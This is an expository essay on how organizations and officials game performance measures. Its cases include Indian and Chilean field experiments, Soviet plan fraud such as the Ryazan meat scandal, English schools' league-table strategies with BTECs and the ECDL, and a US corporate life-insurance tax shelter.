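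The plants responded as well, cutting their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants cut theirs the most, which makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. So the improvement was real, unlike much of the attendance recorded in the nurses' registers.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. They also have nonrandomized evidence that linking pay to accuracy in the second year helped. The comparison suggests that rotating audit firms is not enough alone. The old rules already limited a firm to three years in a row at the same plant, but the next firm still depended on the plant for its fee.

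### A planning game in the laboratory

The Indian and Chilean trials did not follow individuals closely enough to record when each began to game. In a laboratory, researchers can record every choice. In *Gaming Against Managers in Incentive Systems* (1999), Cooper, Kagel and colleagues had Chinese students and managers play a game based on the *ratchet effect*, the practice of holding back output because good results this year raise next year's target.

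In this game, a manager can earn more over two years by holding back production in the first. Suppose a productive factory earns a bonus of 10 this year if it produces all it can, or 7 if it holds back. The planner then sets next year's target, which is worth 8 to the factory if it is easy and 3 if it is tough. A manager who looks only at this year produces all he can, reveals that his factory is productive, and gets the tough target, for a total of 13. If he holds back and the planner mistakes his factory for a less productive one, he gets the easy target, for a total of 15.

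Holding back helps a manager only if the planner responds to low output with an easy target, so the manager has to work out how the planner will interpret the factory's output. If every productive factory holds back, all factories produce the same amount, and the planner can't tell which ones are more productive. Economists call this a *pooling equilibrium*.

Players moved towards the pooling equilibrium only gradually and never reached it completely. Play developed similarly among students and managers, with high and low pay, and under different descriptions of the game. This is probably the clearest experimental evidence that gaming grows gradually, since the players had no inspectors to bribe and no supervisors to excuse them. But the result is about groups, and as with the hundred schools, each player may have worked out the strategy suddenly.

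When the researchers raised the payments fivefold, more people held back from the beginning. Evidently, at least some players could work out the advantage of holding back before they had much experience with the planner, if enough money depended on it. An insider with a lot at stake may therefore start gaming a new measure much sooner than the average pace of learning suggests.

The managers had dealt with planners at work. These managers held back more often when the instructions called the players planners and managers instead of using neutral terms, but the change in wording made hardly any difference to the students. A plausible explanation is that the managers had learned a strategy at work but did not recognize that the abstract version of the game called for it. If so, insiders may apply what they learned from one evaluator to another only when they notice the resemblance.

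Later experiments suggest that two things can prevent such restraint. *Output restriction and the ratchet effect* (2018) describes an experiment in which people did a real work task and earned a fixed amount for each unit they produced. The ratchet effect disappeared under one version of the rules but returned when workers could talk to each other. Apparently, holding back was worthwhile only if some workers agreed to do it. General Electric's employees may likewise have had to agree among themselves before generous ratings benefited them.

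Gaming a scheme is also harder when people don't understand it. In field and laboratory experiments, the economist David Huffman and his colleagues found that workers under a complicated incentive scheme put in more effort than a fully rational worker would have. The complexity misled some workers more than others, depending partly on their cognitive ability. An employer who relies on this confusion runs the risk that one worker will figure out the scheme and explain it to the rest.

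### The length of a trial and the size of the stakes

Random assignment makes these experiments better evidence about causes than most performance records. The entry of more honest firms into the market does not explain why the Gujarat auditors became honest, and the Chilean vendors in the unpredictable group did not choose their inspectors. Experimenters also know when the evaluation changed, whereas people studying a measure's history often have to guess when insiders first felt pressure from it. Mystery shoppers and repeat measurements can detect gaming while it is happening, long before a scandal or a new test exposes it.

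But the result may depend on when the experiment ends. If Banerjee and colleagues had stopped after six months, they would have reported that a stamping machine roughly doubled nurses' attendance. A longer ban might have reversed the Chilean result on frequency, as it does in the model. The Gujarat trial lasted two years, which was too short to show whether auditors would eventually have found a way to influence the engineers who checked them.

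The people in these trials also had limited means. A fish vendor can buy a cooler and a nurse can break a machine, but neither can assign a team of engineers to the problem for years, as Volkswagen did. Laboratory players have even less to gain and usually play for only a few hours, whereas Soviet factory managers played the ratchet game for their whole careers, with their bonuses and sometimes their freedom at risk.

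## Archives and case files from the Soviet planned economy

Soviet planners set production targets for each ministry and region, and officials there divided them among their factories and farms. Industrial targets were usually set in rubles at fixed prices, while those for food and timber were set by weight or volume. Managers' incomes and reputations depended on the ratio of output to target. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010) reports that a factory director whose monthly output fell one percent short lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of his basic salary, and in some cases as much as 200 percent.

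Harrison takes these figures from *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), in which the American economist Joseph Berliner drew on interviews with Soviet émigrés. Berliner described managers who hoarded materials and workers, preferred products that were easy to make, and rushed to fill their quotas at the end of each period. If they still fell short, they "prolonged" the month by counting some of the next month's output. Émigrés often knew of these practices only second-hand, so the archives that opened later are a useful check on their accounts.

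The unit of measurement also affects what a factory chooses to make, because a target in tons favors heavy goods and one in rubles favors expensive goods. The familiar story of a nail factory that fills its quota with a single giant nail comes from a cartoon, not from factory records, but the archives contain cases almost as absurd. In December 1960, builders in the city of Cheliabinsk finished more than half of the housing planned for that year. In the last days of the month, city leaders accepted 36 apartment blocks that lacked such things as floors, plaster, water, heating and, in some cases, a roof. Repairs to the housing the city had added the year before cost 11 million rubles.

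### Holding back to keep next year's target down

The ratchet effect, which the laboratory players faced over two simulated years, was prominent in discussions of Soviet planning, as Bhaskar notes in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, models a factory over many periods, with targets that depend partly on its past results.

Suppose planners pay a factory 100 rubles for each ton above its target, and each year they raise the target by half of the excess. An extra ton this year earns 100 rubles, but it raises next year's target by half a ton, which costs the factory 50 rubles. That year's excess is also half a ton smaller, so the following year's target is only a quarter of a ton higher than it would have been, which costs 25 rubles. The later losses are 12.5 rubles, 6.25 rubles and so on, and together the losses eventually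 cancel the whole 100 rubles, so the factory gains only by being paid earlier.

A manager who thinks a few years ahead therefore has little reason to produce that ton, and may prefer to keep the spare capacity hidden in case supplies fail in a later year. He can do this only if planners don't know what the factory could produce. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) likewise assumes that a firm generally knows more about its own capacity than the planner does.

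The fraud cases Harrison found are consistent with this. In the 16 cases where he could compare the false report with the target, the lowest claim was 100 percent of the target and the median was 100.9 percent, even though managers could earn generous rewards for exceeding the plan. Managers may have feared a higher target, but those who invented their figures also had reason to avoid attention. The auditors in Gujarat, who faced no ratchet, also chose false readings just inside the legal limit.

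### What the court and party files contain

Harrison worked from two sets of records, trial summaries and Communist Party investigation files. In July 1946 a secret government decree ordered prosecutors to stop being lenient about *pripiski*, the Russian term for fictitious output that managers "added on" to their reports. Courts held 160 trials between October 1946 and June 1947, and the justice ministries of the Soviet republics sent Moscow summaries of 59 of them. The party files come from its control commission, which investigated misconduct by party members. They contain 101 investigations of plan fraud from 1943 to 1962, and the investigators considered 88 proven.

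The frauds were large. Where the files give a figure, the average shortfall that managers covered up was 25 percent of the plan in the trials and 22 percent in the party cases. The average loss to the state was about 125,000 rubles in the trials and 1.7 million in the party cases, at a time when the average monthly wage was between 570 and 1,000 rubles.

| How managers covered the shortfall | Proven party cases | Share in agriculture |
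|---|---|---|
| Used hidden land, equipment or workers | 5 | 20% |
| Counted unfinished output and delivered it late | 21 | 0% |
| Reported substandard or fictitious goods | 15 | 20% |
| Arranged false or repeated sales with the buyer | 23 | 96% |
| Unclear from the file | 31 | 19% |

Some cases appear in more than one row. Hidden reserves are probably far more common than the five cases suggest. All five were discovered because the manager was also guilty of other abuses, such as corruption or nepotism, and an insider reported him.

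Late delivery was typical of industry. On 31 August 1943 a tank factory in Cheliabinsk reported that it had met its August target, but it did not meet it until 15 September. This left it 44 percent short of its September target at the end of that month. The regional party secretary knew, and told the director to make up the difference by 5 October. On 2 October the factory reported that it had produced 100.3 percent of its September target, though it needed until the 15th to do so. The scheme seems to have failed because the minister congratulated the factory on winning third prize in a national competition, and workers who knew the truth began to grumble.

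Farms could meet their sales targets by selling produce that didn't exist. Ukraine's government had allowed them to meet the plan with promises of later delivery. In November 1960, officials in the Ukrainian district of Ovruch met local farm managers and bought 2,000 tons of potatoes on paper, for delivery in the spring. The state purchasing office paid 340 rubles a ton, or 680,000 rubles. In the spring the farms had no potatoes to deliver, so they bought them back at the retail price of 700 rubles a ton, or 1.4 million rubles. The farms had met their sales target and the office had made its planned profit, but the farms had lost 720,000 rubles and workers in eastern Ukraine had no potatoes.

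### Conspiracies and penalties

A factory that reports goods it hasn't delivered needs the buyer to keep quiet, so these frauds usually involved several people. Trials averaged about three defendants, and party cases about five culprits. False and repeated sales involved more than twelve people on average, and 76 officials shared the secret in the largest case.

Harrison argues that groups of three to five people were the best at avoiding detection, because they were big enough to include a buyer or a superior who would back up the story and small enough to stay loyal. He infers their success from a shortage of such groups in the records. The inference is shaky, since the group sizes he lists for the trials account for only 48 of the 59 cases, and the party files contain 34 groups of this size.

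Penalties depended on when and where a manager was caught. Courts convicted 242 of the 249 people charged between October 1946 and January 1947. Most went to prison, and four received death sentences. Judges also punished conspiracy itself. For frauds of the same size, each additional defendant added about five months to the average sentence and more than a year to the longest. In the party investigations, which usually concerned much bigger frauds, four in five cases ended with a transfer to another post or something milder. Officials considered prosecution in only one case in seven, and Harrison found no link between the severity of the penalty and the size of the fraud.

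Managers near Moscow seem to have been better protected from trial. The fifth of the population that lived closest to the city accounted for half of the party investigations but less than a tenth of the trials. The most distant fifth accounted for more than a third of the trials but only 7 percent of the investigations.

The authorities had several reasons to be lenient. Experienced managers were scarce, and the party had invested in them. Everyone had to break some rules to meet the plan, so an official who found a violation often couldn't tell whether the manager was serving himself or the state. Evidence of past offenses also made a subordinate easier to control, and superiors were often willing to promote people they could expose. If a target was impossible, punishing the manager who had lied about meeting it would draw attention to the people who had set it.

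Local party leaders were supposed to expose false reports, but they won promotion by showing that factories and farms in their area had met the plan. They evaluated the managers below them, and their own superiors in Moscow judged them by the same figures. The health officials in Udaipur excused absent nurses partly to avoid complaints, whereas a Soviet regional leader who exposed a fraud would have lowered his own results.

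Moscow tried to curb false reporting by assigning checks to specialized agencies for statistics, party discipline and police work. Whistleblowers could write to these agencies, but they were often accusing their own bosses, and retaliation was normal. False reporting continued. Investigators were already calling it *pripiski* in the 1930s, soon after central planning began, and in 1989 a Soviet statistical official told an interviewer that it was "a system" that still operated after decades of checks.

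### Three waves of fraud

The economist Alec Nove proposed in 1956, when nobody could test the idea, that Soviet managers probably cheated about as much in one year as in another. If so, official figures would overstate the level of output but not its growth.

The number of trials can't show how often managers lied, because it reflects the decree. The Russian republic held about 40 trials in October 1946, fewer each month after that, and almost none by the following summer. By then prosecutors had found nobody who had committed an offense since the decree. It may have frightened managers into honesty, or prosecutors may have stopped looking.

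The party cases are more informative, because Harrison could date them by when the fraud took place. They peaked during the war, again in 1952, and much more sharply in 1960, and fell to almost nothing after each peak. The methods also changed. In 1943 and 1944, nearly all the cases involved late delivery. False and repeated sales first appeared in the cases from 1947 to 1952 and dominated those from 1957 to 1961.

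Harrison thinks these were real waves of fraud, not bursts of enforcement. In a crackdown, investigators pursue small offenses they used to ignore, so the average size of a fraud should fall as the number of cases rises. In his data, the average size grew by more than 10 percent for each additional case in a year. The control commission also apologized in 1961 for neglecting warnings about false reports in agriculture.

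This is a reasonable argument, but the 1960 peak is still hard to interpret. A huge fraud in the Ryazan region came to light that autumn, and Moscow ordered investigations elsewhere. Investigators looking for similar schemes would have found mainly recent and large ones, which would produce the same pattern. The cases also average fewer than five a year, a tiny number for a country with tens of thousands of enterprises.

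Harrison can't find a change in economic conditions that would explain the waves, so he suggests that managers copied each other. Seeing others get away with false reports would have made them more confident about trying it themselves, somewhat as people in Granovetter's model join a riot once enough others have. But the growth in false sales on farms coincided with a campaign for more meat, which gave managers a new reason to use any method they already knew.

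### The Ryazan meat campaign

In December 1958, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev launched a campaign to match American meat consumption by 1965. Ryazan, a farming region southeast of Moscow, had delivered 48,400 tons of meat that year, and its party conference pledged 75,000 tons for 1959. A few days later, an official arrived from Moscow with a request, supposedly from Khrushchev, to double the pledge (Gorlizki, 2013, *Scandal in Riazan*). The regional party leader, Aleksei Larionov, agreed. On 16 December 1959, he announced that Ryazan had delivered 150,000 tons.

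A commission from Moscow later worked out where the meat had come from.

| Origin of the reported meat | Tons |
|---|---|
| Ryazan's real production | 60,000 |
| Meat and cattle bought on other markets, often outside the region | 39,500 |
| Cattle supposedly left on farms to fatten, some of them counted twice or invented | 31,200 |
| Fictitious sales | 16,800 |

The fictitious sales relied on a rule that let regions sell half of their above-plan meat to local people through cooperative stores. The cooperatives instead sold the meat back to the farms, which delivered it to the state again as new meat. With false receipts, they could repeat this as often as they liked, even without any meat. Gorlizki thinks the commission's estimate for this method is probably too low.

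The methods all seem to predate 1959. Officials testified that false reporting in Ryazan had begun around 1954 with milk. In June of that year the new agriculture secretary, V. P. Zenin, telephoned a city official and told him to include three days of July's production in the June figures, the trick Berliner's émigrés had described. In December 1958, just before Ryazan's campaign began, district officials in another region had sent farm managers to buy butter in Moscow and Leningrad shops and deliver it to the state a second time. The scheme brought in only a ton and a half of dairy products.

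Earlier gaming also helped to produce the impossible target. Khrushchev chose Ryazan to lead the meat campaign because its milk production had apparently tripled between 1953 and 1958, but part of that increase was fictitious. Larionov then pledged 200,000 tons of meat for 1960, although the ratchet effect predicts that managers will report just enough to meet the plan.

So pressure from above meant that officials had to use known methods on a much larger scale. But pressure alone doesn't explain why they took such risks. Gorlizki shows this by comparing Ryazan with Kirov, a similar region whose leader, Aleksandr Pcheliakov, was competing with Larionov to be the country's meat champion. Kirov delivered about 97,000 tons in 1959. It bought about 37,000 of these from the population, which was legal and fairly safe. But it claimed only 3,100 tons of cattle left to fatten and less than 1,000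 tons of fictitious sales.

Gorlizki attributes the difference to trust. Larionov protected his district secretaries, the party officials who ran the region's districts. Of the 18 he relied on in 1956, 15 were still in their posts in May 1960. His old allies ran all five of the districts with the most fictitious sales, which together accounted for over a third of the regional total. Pcheliakov, whose region had 42 districts, replaced 40 district first secretaries in two years. Officials who expected him to blame them if anything went wrong had little reason to forge receipts for him, and many of them wrote to Moscow to complain about him.

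This compares only two regions, and Ryazan had also made the more extreme pledge for 1959. But Pcheliakov raised Kirov's target for 1960 to 180,000 tons, and fictitious sales in the first half of that year were still at most 895 tons. The explanation also fits the rest of Harrison's evidence, since a false sale needs cooperation from farms, stores, purchasing offices and accountants. Insiders may not trust a ruthless evaluator enough to lie for him, which would reduce this kind of gaming.

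Promises spread between regions. Pcheliakov said afterwards that it had been hard to restrain himself when others were pledging two or three times their plan. Once a neighbor had promised three times its plan, a modest pledge looked like a failure. Tula was one of the regions he named, and Kometchikov, in *The Tula's «Ryazan affair»*, treats events there in 1959 and 1960 as a local version of the scandal. Copying also made the frauds easier to detect, because the regions couldn't all meet their pledges by buying each other's meat.

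### Who knew in Moscow

Several officials had good evidence against Ryazan during the campaign. In the spring of 1959, inspectors from the agriculture ministry found deception on 11 state farms and forged receipts at a meat plant. Larionov and two colleagues went to Moscow, and the investigation stopped. In October, Ryazan reported more than 26,000 tons of meat in ten days, and suspicious statisticians sent two officials to check. Their office recalled them after Zenin and Larionov telephoned to protest.

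In April 1960, a procurement official, Aleksei Evtiukhin, wrote to Khrushchev and the party control commission that stores and farms in his district had bought and sold meat on paper, and asked where the meat was. The district secretary called a meeting at which 13 speakers attacked Evtiukhin as a drunkard and a degenerate, then collected more than 60 signatures on a letter calling his claims slander. Averkii Aristov, who in effect ran the party bureau responsible for Russia, later asked how Moscow could have doubted so many comrades, and admitted that he had not acted on warnings because he trusted Larionov.

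Some of the gaming had official permission. Moscow had originally capped the cattle left to fatten at 10,000 tons. According to Zenin, the head of the Russian government got Khrushchev's approval to raise the cap to 31,200 tons. Khrushchev probably did not know how many of the cattle were imaginary. But he had visited the region, praised its pledge in public and held a reception for its leaders at the Kremlin, and false figures would mean that his own campaign had failed too.

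The deception ended when the shortage of meat and the region's debts of almost 350 million rubles became too large to hide. Larionov killed himself in September 1960, on the eve of his dismissal. The party expelled five officials in the region and prosecuted none. For a while its leaders maintained that Ryazan had met its plan twice over, with about 102,000 tons, although a member of the party's top body had told a meeting that the real figure was 60,000. Harrison notes in the liars' defense that Ryazan could have met its target more honestly by slaughtering even more of its herd, which would have been worse for consumers in later years.

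### The Uzbek cotton affair

The evidence on Uzbekistan is much thinner. The republic was the Soviet Union's main supplier of cotton, and Moscow kept asking for more. Brown's *Qoralash* summarizes the official investigations of the 1980s, which found that the republic's leaders had falsified cotton reports for decades and defrauded Moscow of billions of rubles. Facts and Details' *Late Soviet Period in Uzbekistan*, a reference page based on Wikipedia, dates the fraud to 1976–1983.

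The shorter period would fit a sudden escalation under rising targets, while the longer one would fit a habit that grew slowly. Harrison's files include one case from 1958, in which a cotton farm in Uzbekistan used undeclared land to overstate its yields. Cotton figures could be falsified long before 1976, then, and nothing in these accounts suggests that a new method spread in the 1970s. Higher demands from Moscow are a more likely cause of any escalation, but this is a guess without yearly figures for real and reported harvests.

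Money seems to have mattered more in the Uzbek cotton fraud than in Ryazan, where officials mostly gained reputation. Moscow paid for cotton that didn't exist, and officials shared the proceeds. According to investigators cited in the Los Angeles Times' *New Uzbek Anti-Corruption Arrests Told*, hundreds and perhaps thousands of people passed bribes back and forth, and the cover-ups multiplied. People who took a share had a reason to protect the scheme even in years when they could have met the target.

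Sharaf Rashidov led the republic's party for more than two decades and was a longtime ally of the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev. The investigator Telman Gdlian arrived in the spring of 1983, a few months after Brezhnev's death, according to an article republished in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Up Against the “Mafia”*. The timing suggests that the scandal began when Rashidov lost his protector, but it is little evidence of when the fraud began. The case files are also disputed. Some of the accused later said that investigators had fabricated evidence and tortured them into confessing, and many Uzbek historians regard the affair as a political campaign by Moscow. Soviet leaders had a motive to blame the republic, because officials in Moscow's ministries had also taken part in the fraud.

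## Studies of how a known method spreads between organizations

Soviet frauds entered the record only when someone exposed them. English secondary schools found a legal way to raise their results, so they used it openly and government statisticians counted its use every year.

The government publishes league tables that compare schools by their exam results. In the 2000s the main figure was the share of 16-year-olds who had at least five GCSEs at grade C or above, or the equivalent in other qualifications. From 2001 the government's curriculum agency, the QCA, worked to bring all approved qualifications into the tables. A BTEC First Diploma, a vocational course, counted as four GCSEs, so a pupil who passed it needed only one more to reach five. *The impact of accountability reforms on the Key Stage 4 curriculum* (Parameshwaran and Thomson, 2015) points out that exam boards had designed many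 such courses to take only as long as three GCSEs.

The QCA had seen the risk by October 2002, when it wrote that the people it had consulted thought it "inevitable" that schools would try to maximize their results, but expected most decisions to be in students' best interests. *Review of Vocational Education* (Wolf, 2011), a report for the education secretary, quotes the passage.

### Vocational awards in the league tables

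According to the Department for Education's January 2012 press release *Performance tables*, pupils achieved 15,000 of these equivalent qualifications in 2004 and 575,000 in 2010. Wolf's figures for the main vocational awards add up to about 14,600 and 597,000, so the official numbers are roughly right. The official numbers count awards, though, and one pupil could earn several.

The starting point for the fortyfold increase is also misleadingly low. Full Fact's *Has there been a 40-fold increase in the number of vocational qualifications?* (2012) notes that it leaves out the GNVQ, an older vocational qualification that the government was phasing out. Fifteen-year-olds apparently earned 91,768 GNVQs in 2002/03, and vocational awards grew 6.5-fold from that figure by 2010. The number of 15-year-olds entered for the GNVQ had itself risen from 22,413 in 2001 to 123,600 in 2003, according to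 a minister's parliamentary answer in Hansard (2004). The other courses are hard to trace back that far because the government first collected all vocational results for its performance measures in 2004, according to the QCA's *Report on vocational learning provision at key stage 4*.

The steepest growth was in vocational awards at level 2, the level of a good GCSE pass.

| School year | Level 2 vocational awards | Multiple of the year before | Percentage points that BTECs and other equivalents, except GNVQs, added to the headline figure |
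|---|---|---|---|
| 2003/04 | 1,882 | – | – |
| 2004/05 | 6,298 | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| 2005/06 | 24,791 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 2006/07 | 73,119 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 2007/08 | 187,538 | 2.6 | 8.6 |
| 2008/09 | 297,620 | 1.6 | 12.5 |
| 2009/10 | 462,182 | 1.6 | 17.6 |

The share of pupils who reached the target rose from 56.8 to 75.4 percent between 2004/05 and 2009/10. Ordinary GCSEs account for 4.6 of those 18.6 percentage points. Nearly all the rest came from BTECs and other equivalents, after subtracting the 3.4 points that schools lost when the GNVQ disappeared.

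The yearly increase grew from about 4,400 awards in the first year to 165,000 in the last, which fits the earlier model of copying better than the one of independent discovery. But the QCA was adding more qualifications to the tables over the same years, and exam boards were launching new ones. The totals also can't show whether more schools joined in or the same schools entered more pupils.

Exam boards probably did much of the spreading, because they compete to sell qualifications to schools. According to Tes' *ICT switch gives leg up the league tables*, one board, OCR, launched a level 2 course in ICT (information and communication technology) and soon had more than 26,500 pupils from over 300 schools. OCR expected 1,800 schools to sign up, about half of all secondary schools in England and Wales. A consortium of local authorities had already given teaching materials to around 1,200 schools.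 Schools could therefore learn about the course from the board or a local authority, without hearing about it from a neighboring school.

### Gaming or real demand

Wolf concluded that schools were entering pupils for these awards to improve their league table positions. She inferred this from the speed of the growth and the lack of any other explanation, and people who gave evidence to her review agreed. Speed alone is weak evidence of gaming, though, since a good new course can also become popular fast. Some pupils choose vocational courses because of the jobs they want.

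Older students are a more informative comparison. If teenagers or employers had suddenly come to value vocational courses, enrolment among students over 16 should have jumped too, but Wolf found no sudden change in that age group. The comparison is imperfect because colleges had taught BTECs to older students for years and so had less room to expand.

The choice of subjects also points to gaming. Parameshwaran and Thomson found that most of the growth was in ICT and applied science, with some in sport. Few pupils took vocational courses in design and technology or home economics. Schools responding to demand for practical training would presumably have expanded those courses too, although workshops and kitchens cost more than classrooms.

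The best test came when the government removed the reward. Starting with the 2014 tables, it cut the number of equivalent qualifications that counted from 3,175 to 125. Each of the 125 counted as one GCSE at most, and only two could count per pupil. Schools could still teach the other courses if they thought them worthwhile.

FFT Education Datalab, a research group that analyzes school data, studied the pupils most affected. It identified 71,000 pupils in 2012, 13 percent of the year group, who had relied heavily on qualifications the government later removed. It then used characteristics such as earlier test results, poverty and school attended to find the pupils in 2014 who would probably have done the same.

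Entries for the qualifications removed from the league tables fell from 4.6 to 1.4 per pupil, while GCSE entries rose from 4.9 to 6.2. If the remaining 1.4 entries reflect real demand, schools made about 70 percent of the earlier entries because of the league tables. This estimate may be too high, because schools needed room in the timetable for courses that still counted in the tables and may have dropped other courses that pupils valued. In a survey reported in IPPR's *The impact of league table reform on vocational education in schools*, 60 percent of school leaders had reduced their vocational courses at this level or planned to. Two-thirds of the leaders whose schools were cutting back gave the new tables as the reason.

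The removed courses had also been generously scored. In 2012 these pupils averaged a full grade higher in them than in their GCSEs. The courses could also close off options. Wolf met pupils taking BTEC science who intended to go on to science A levels, which the course did not prepare them for.

It is less clear that pupils gained when schools dropped the courses. FFT Education Datalab's *Crying Wolf part two* (2019) found that pupils affected by the reform were almost seven percentage points less likely than earlier pupils to have five good GCSEs or equivalents by age 18. But counting equivalents favors the earlier pupils if those qualifications were easier to pass, which is disputed.

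### The European Computer Driving Licence

Within about a year of the reform, schools were taking up a new method. One qualification that still counted was the European Computer Driving Licence (ECDL), a certificate in everyday computer skills from BCS, the chartered institute for IT. BCS had introduced a school version in September 2013.

The government was also preparing a new headline measure, Progress 8, which it introduced in 2016. Progress 8 compares a pupil's average grade in eight subjects with the average of pupils who had similar results at the end of primary school. The ECDL could count as one of the eight subjects. FFT Education Datalab compared the points pupils earned from the ECDL with the same pupils' GCSE average.

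| ECDL grade | Same pupils' average GCSE points | Points in the league tables | Advantage of the ECDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 4.0 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Merit | 4.3 | 6 | 1.7 |
| Distinction | 4.6 | 7 | 2.4 |
| Starred distinction | 5.3 | 8 | 2.7 |

A pupil who gets a distinction in the ECDL instead of her usual 4.6 points in a GCSE gains 2.4 points in that subject. This raises her average by 0.24, because English and mathematics count double and the total is divided by ten. In 2016, scoring the ECDL in line with pupils' GCSEs would have changed the Progress 8 scores of 123 schools by more than 0.15 each.

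Progress 8 also penalized schools that didn't copy, because it compares pupils with each other. If a quarter of all pupils gain 0.24, the national average rises by 0.06, and the remaining pupils fall 0.06 further behind it even if they did no worse. FFT Education Datalab's *Some MATs look to have been hit hard* (2018) likewise argues that in a zero-sum system it is no surprise when other schools follow.

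Uptake of the ECDL, a fast-track IT qualification, grew quickly. BCS issued 450 ECDL certificates in the first quarter of 2014 and 9,650 in the first quarter of 2015, according to Phillips's *Uptake of three-day ICT ‘GCSE’ soars 2,000 per cent*. Schools Week's *Fast-track ECDL IT qualification pass rate soars by 350* reports that the annual number rose from 26,250 in the year to June 2015 to 117,200 the year after. In 2017 there were 150,000 entries, equal to more than a quarter of the number of pupils taking GCSEs.

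One known channel was the PiXL Club, which advises schools on raising results and encouraged its 1,300 members to consider the ECDL. It suggested entering "vulnerable" pupils, for whom the certificate would be an "insurance policy" if they fell short of five good GCSEs. It also told members that some schools planned to teach the ECDL in an intensive three-day course after the other exams. England had about 3,000 mainstream state secondary schools, so a message to PiXL's members could reach a large share of them.

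PiXL probably helped a method that a few schools had found to reach the rest. It didn't start the trend, since it was describing what some schools already planned to do, and the first twentyfold rise in certificates seems to have come before its message.

BCS disputed that this was gaming. It said that schools wanted to teach digital skills as part of the new computing curriculum, and that some had switched from its other qualifications. It also said that most pupils took the course over 12 or 24 months, and that nobody could teach it properly in three days. Some of the demand was surely real, but a need for computer skills does not explain why some multi-academy trusts, which run groups of state schools, entered fewer than a fifth of their pupils and others more than four-fifths.

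The differences between trusts also make it harder to tell whether schools copied each other. If a trust's managers decide that all its schools will offer the ECDL, those schools will switch together even if no head teacher has learned anything from another. To measure copying, a researcher would have to count each trust as a single decision-maker.

Tes reported that Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, had raised concerns that schools were using the ECDL to game the tables, and that Ofqual had begun to look at how much teaching it involved. In early 2017 the government removed the ECDL from the 2018 tables, even though schools had already started teaching it to the pupils affected. The average Progress 8 score of schools that had entered at least 90 percent of their pupils then fell from 0.20 to −0.04, according to Schools Week's *Progress 8 scores plummet at schools that used controversial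 ECDL qualification*. Other exam reforms happened at the same time, and FFT Education Datalab thought the ECDL explained perhaps half of the largest falls among trusts.

Some schools immediately looked for a replacement. Schools Week's *Schools turn to new IT course in droves after ECDL scrapped* reports that registrations for another IT course rose from 7,769 to more than 14,000 in a year. (The article describes these as schools, but England has too few schools for that, so they are presumably pupils.) The exam board turned schools away because it could not assess everyone who wanted to enter. The course still had less than a tenth as many pupils as the ECDL at its peak.

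### A tax shelter and the directors who knew about it

Companies have better reasons than schools to keep a profitable method to themselves. A tax shelter called corporate-owned life insurance spread among American companies from 1985. In her doctoral dissertation, *The Spread of Aggressive Corporate Tax Reporting*, the accounting scholar Jennifer Brown (2008) traced which companies adopted it and when.

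The shelter worked because a company could deduct loan interest from its taxable income but paid no tax on the interest an insurer credited to its life insurance policies. So companies bought policies on their employees and borrowed against them. Suppose a company borrows $50,000 against a policy at 8 percent, the policy earns 7 percent on that amount, and the tax rate is 35 percent. The loan costs $4,000 a year, or $2,600 after the deduction, while the policy earns $3,500 tax-free. The company makes $900 a year on a transaction that would lose $500 without the tax break.

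Companies first did this with policies on their executives. In 1986 Congress limited the deduction to interest on $50,000 of loans for each insured person. Insurance promoters got around the limit by insuring thousands of ordinary employees. The supermarket chain Winn-Dixie covered nearly all of its 36,000 workers. At $900 each, that would bring in about $32 million a year. Its own plan projected after-tax savings of about $2.7 billion over sixty years.

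Brown searched company accounts and found 44 companies that had adopted the shelter by 1996, more than half of them in the last three years. Copying produces this kind of late acceleration, but Brown suggests that a deadline could also explain it. Companies expected Congress to ban new plans and leave existing ones alone, so they may have rushed to sign up in time. Adoption could then have sped up even if no company learned from another. The sample is also incomplete, since the tax authorities had identified 85 cases by 2000 and were investigating 50 more.

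Similar companies might also adopt the same shelter without copying each other. For example, Brown found that companies with many employees, which had more people to insure, were more likely to adopt. Companies with large foreign operations, which could avoid tax in other ways, were less likely to. Companies whose shares were heavily traded were also less likely to, perhaps because they worried more about their reputation. In one of her estimates, a one-standard-deviation increase in trading cut the chance of adoption from 15 to 8.2 percent.

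To distinguish companies that copied others from those that adopted because they were alike, Brown compared adopters with companies of similar size and market valuation. For each year, she estimated the chance that a company that had not yet adopted would do so, accounting for characteristics such as debt, foreign assets and number of employees. She then tested whether the chance was higher if others in its industry had already adopted, or if it shared an auditor with an adopter, and detected no difference in either case.

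She suggests that rivals couldn't copy the shelter because they couldn't see it. Companies could combine its costs and gains into a small figure within general expenses. The result for auditors is weak evidence, because by 1990 the shelter had already reached clients of all six of the largest accounting firms. Most large companies probably shared an auditor with an adopter from then on, so the comparison had little chance of detecting an effect.

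In the published version of the study, Brown (2011) tested a more private channel, directors who sit on the boards of two companies. Companies that shared a director with an earlier adopter were more likely to adopt the shelter. Brown found weak evidence that it spread between companies in the same area, and still no evidence that it was concentrated in particular industries or among clients of particular auditors.

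A shared director is a plausible channel because board members can learn about a scheme that outsiders can't see. But companies choose their directors, and two boards that pick the same person may already have similar attitudes to tax. The same promoter may also have approached both. The evidence would be stronger if companies adopted the shelter after a merger or other unrelated event gave them a shared director.

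Congress knew about the new version of the shelter by 1990 but did not restrict it effectively until 1996, when it limited the deduction to 20 insured people per company. Courts then rejected the earlier deductions in three cases, ruling that the transactions had no real economic purpose. In 2001 the tax authorities offered to settle with companies that gave up 80 percent of the interest deductions they had claimed.

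### Which methods spread fast

The ECDL went from almost no pupils to more than a quarter of a year group in about three years. The earlier vocational awards took six years to reach their 2010 level, partly because pupils usually spent two years on a course before their results appeared in the tables. The insurance shelter took eleven years to reach the companies in Brown's sample.

All three methods are easy to describe. "Enter your weaker pupils for the ECDL" is enough for a head teacher to act on, and the insurance shelter can be explained in a sentence or two. But some take more work than others. A school could apparently prepare pupils for the ECDL in days, whereas a company using the insurance shelter needed special software, a lender and thousands of policies. A method probably spreads fastest when it is easy both to explain and to use.

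Secrecy also seems to have affected how methods spread. The school methods were legal, so an exam board could advertise them and PiXL could recommend them to its members. The insurance shelter complied with the letter of the law, but companies had reason to keep quiet about it. Their silence hid it for a while from regulators, and also from other companies that might have copied it. A method that is hard to detect can last longer, but it needs a private channel to spread.

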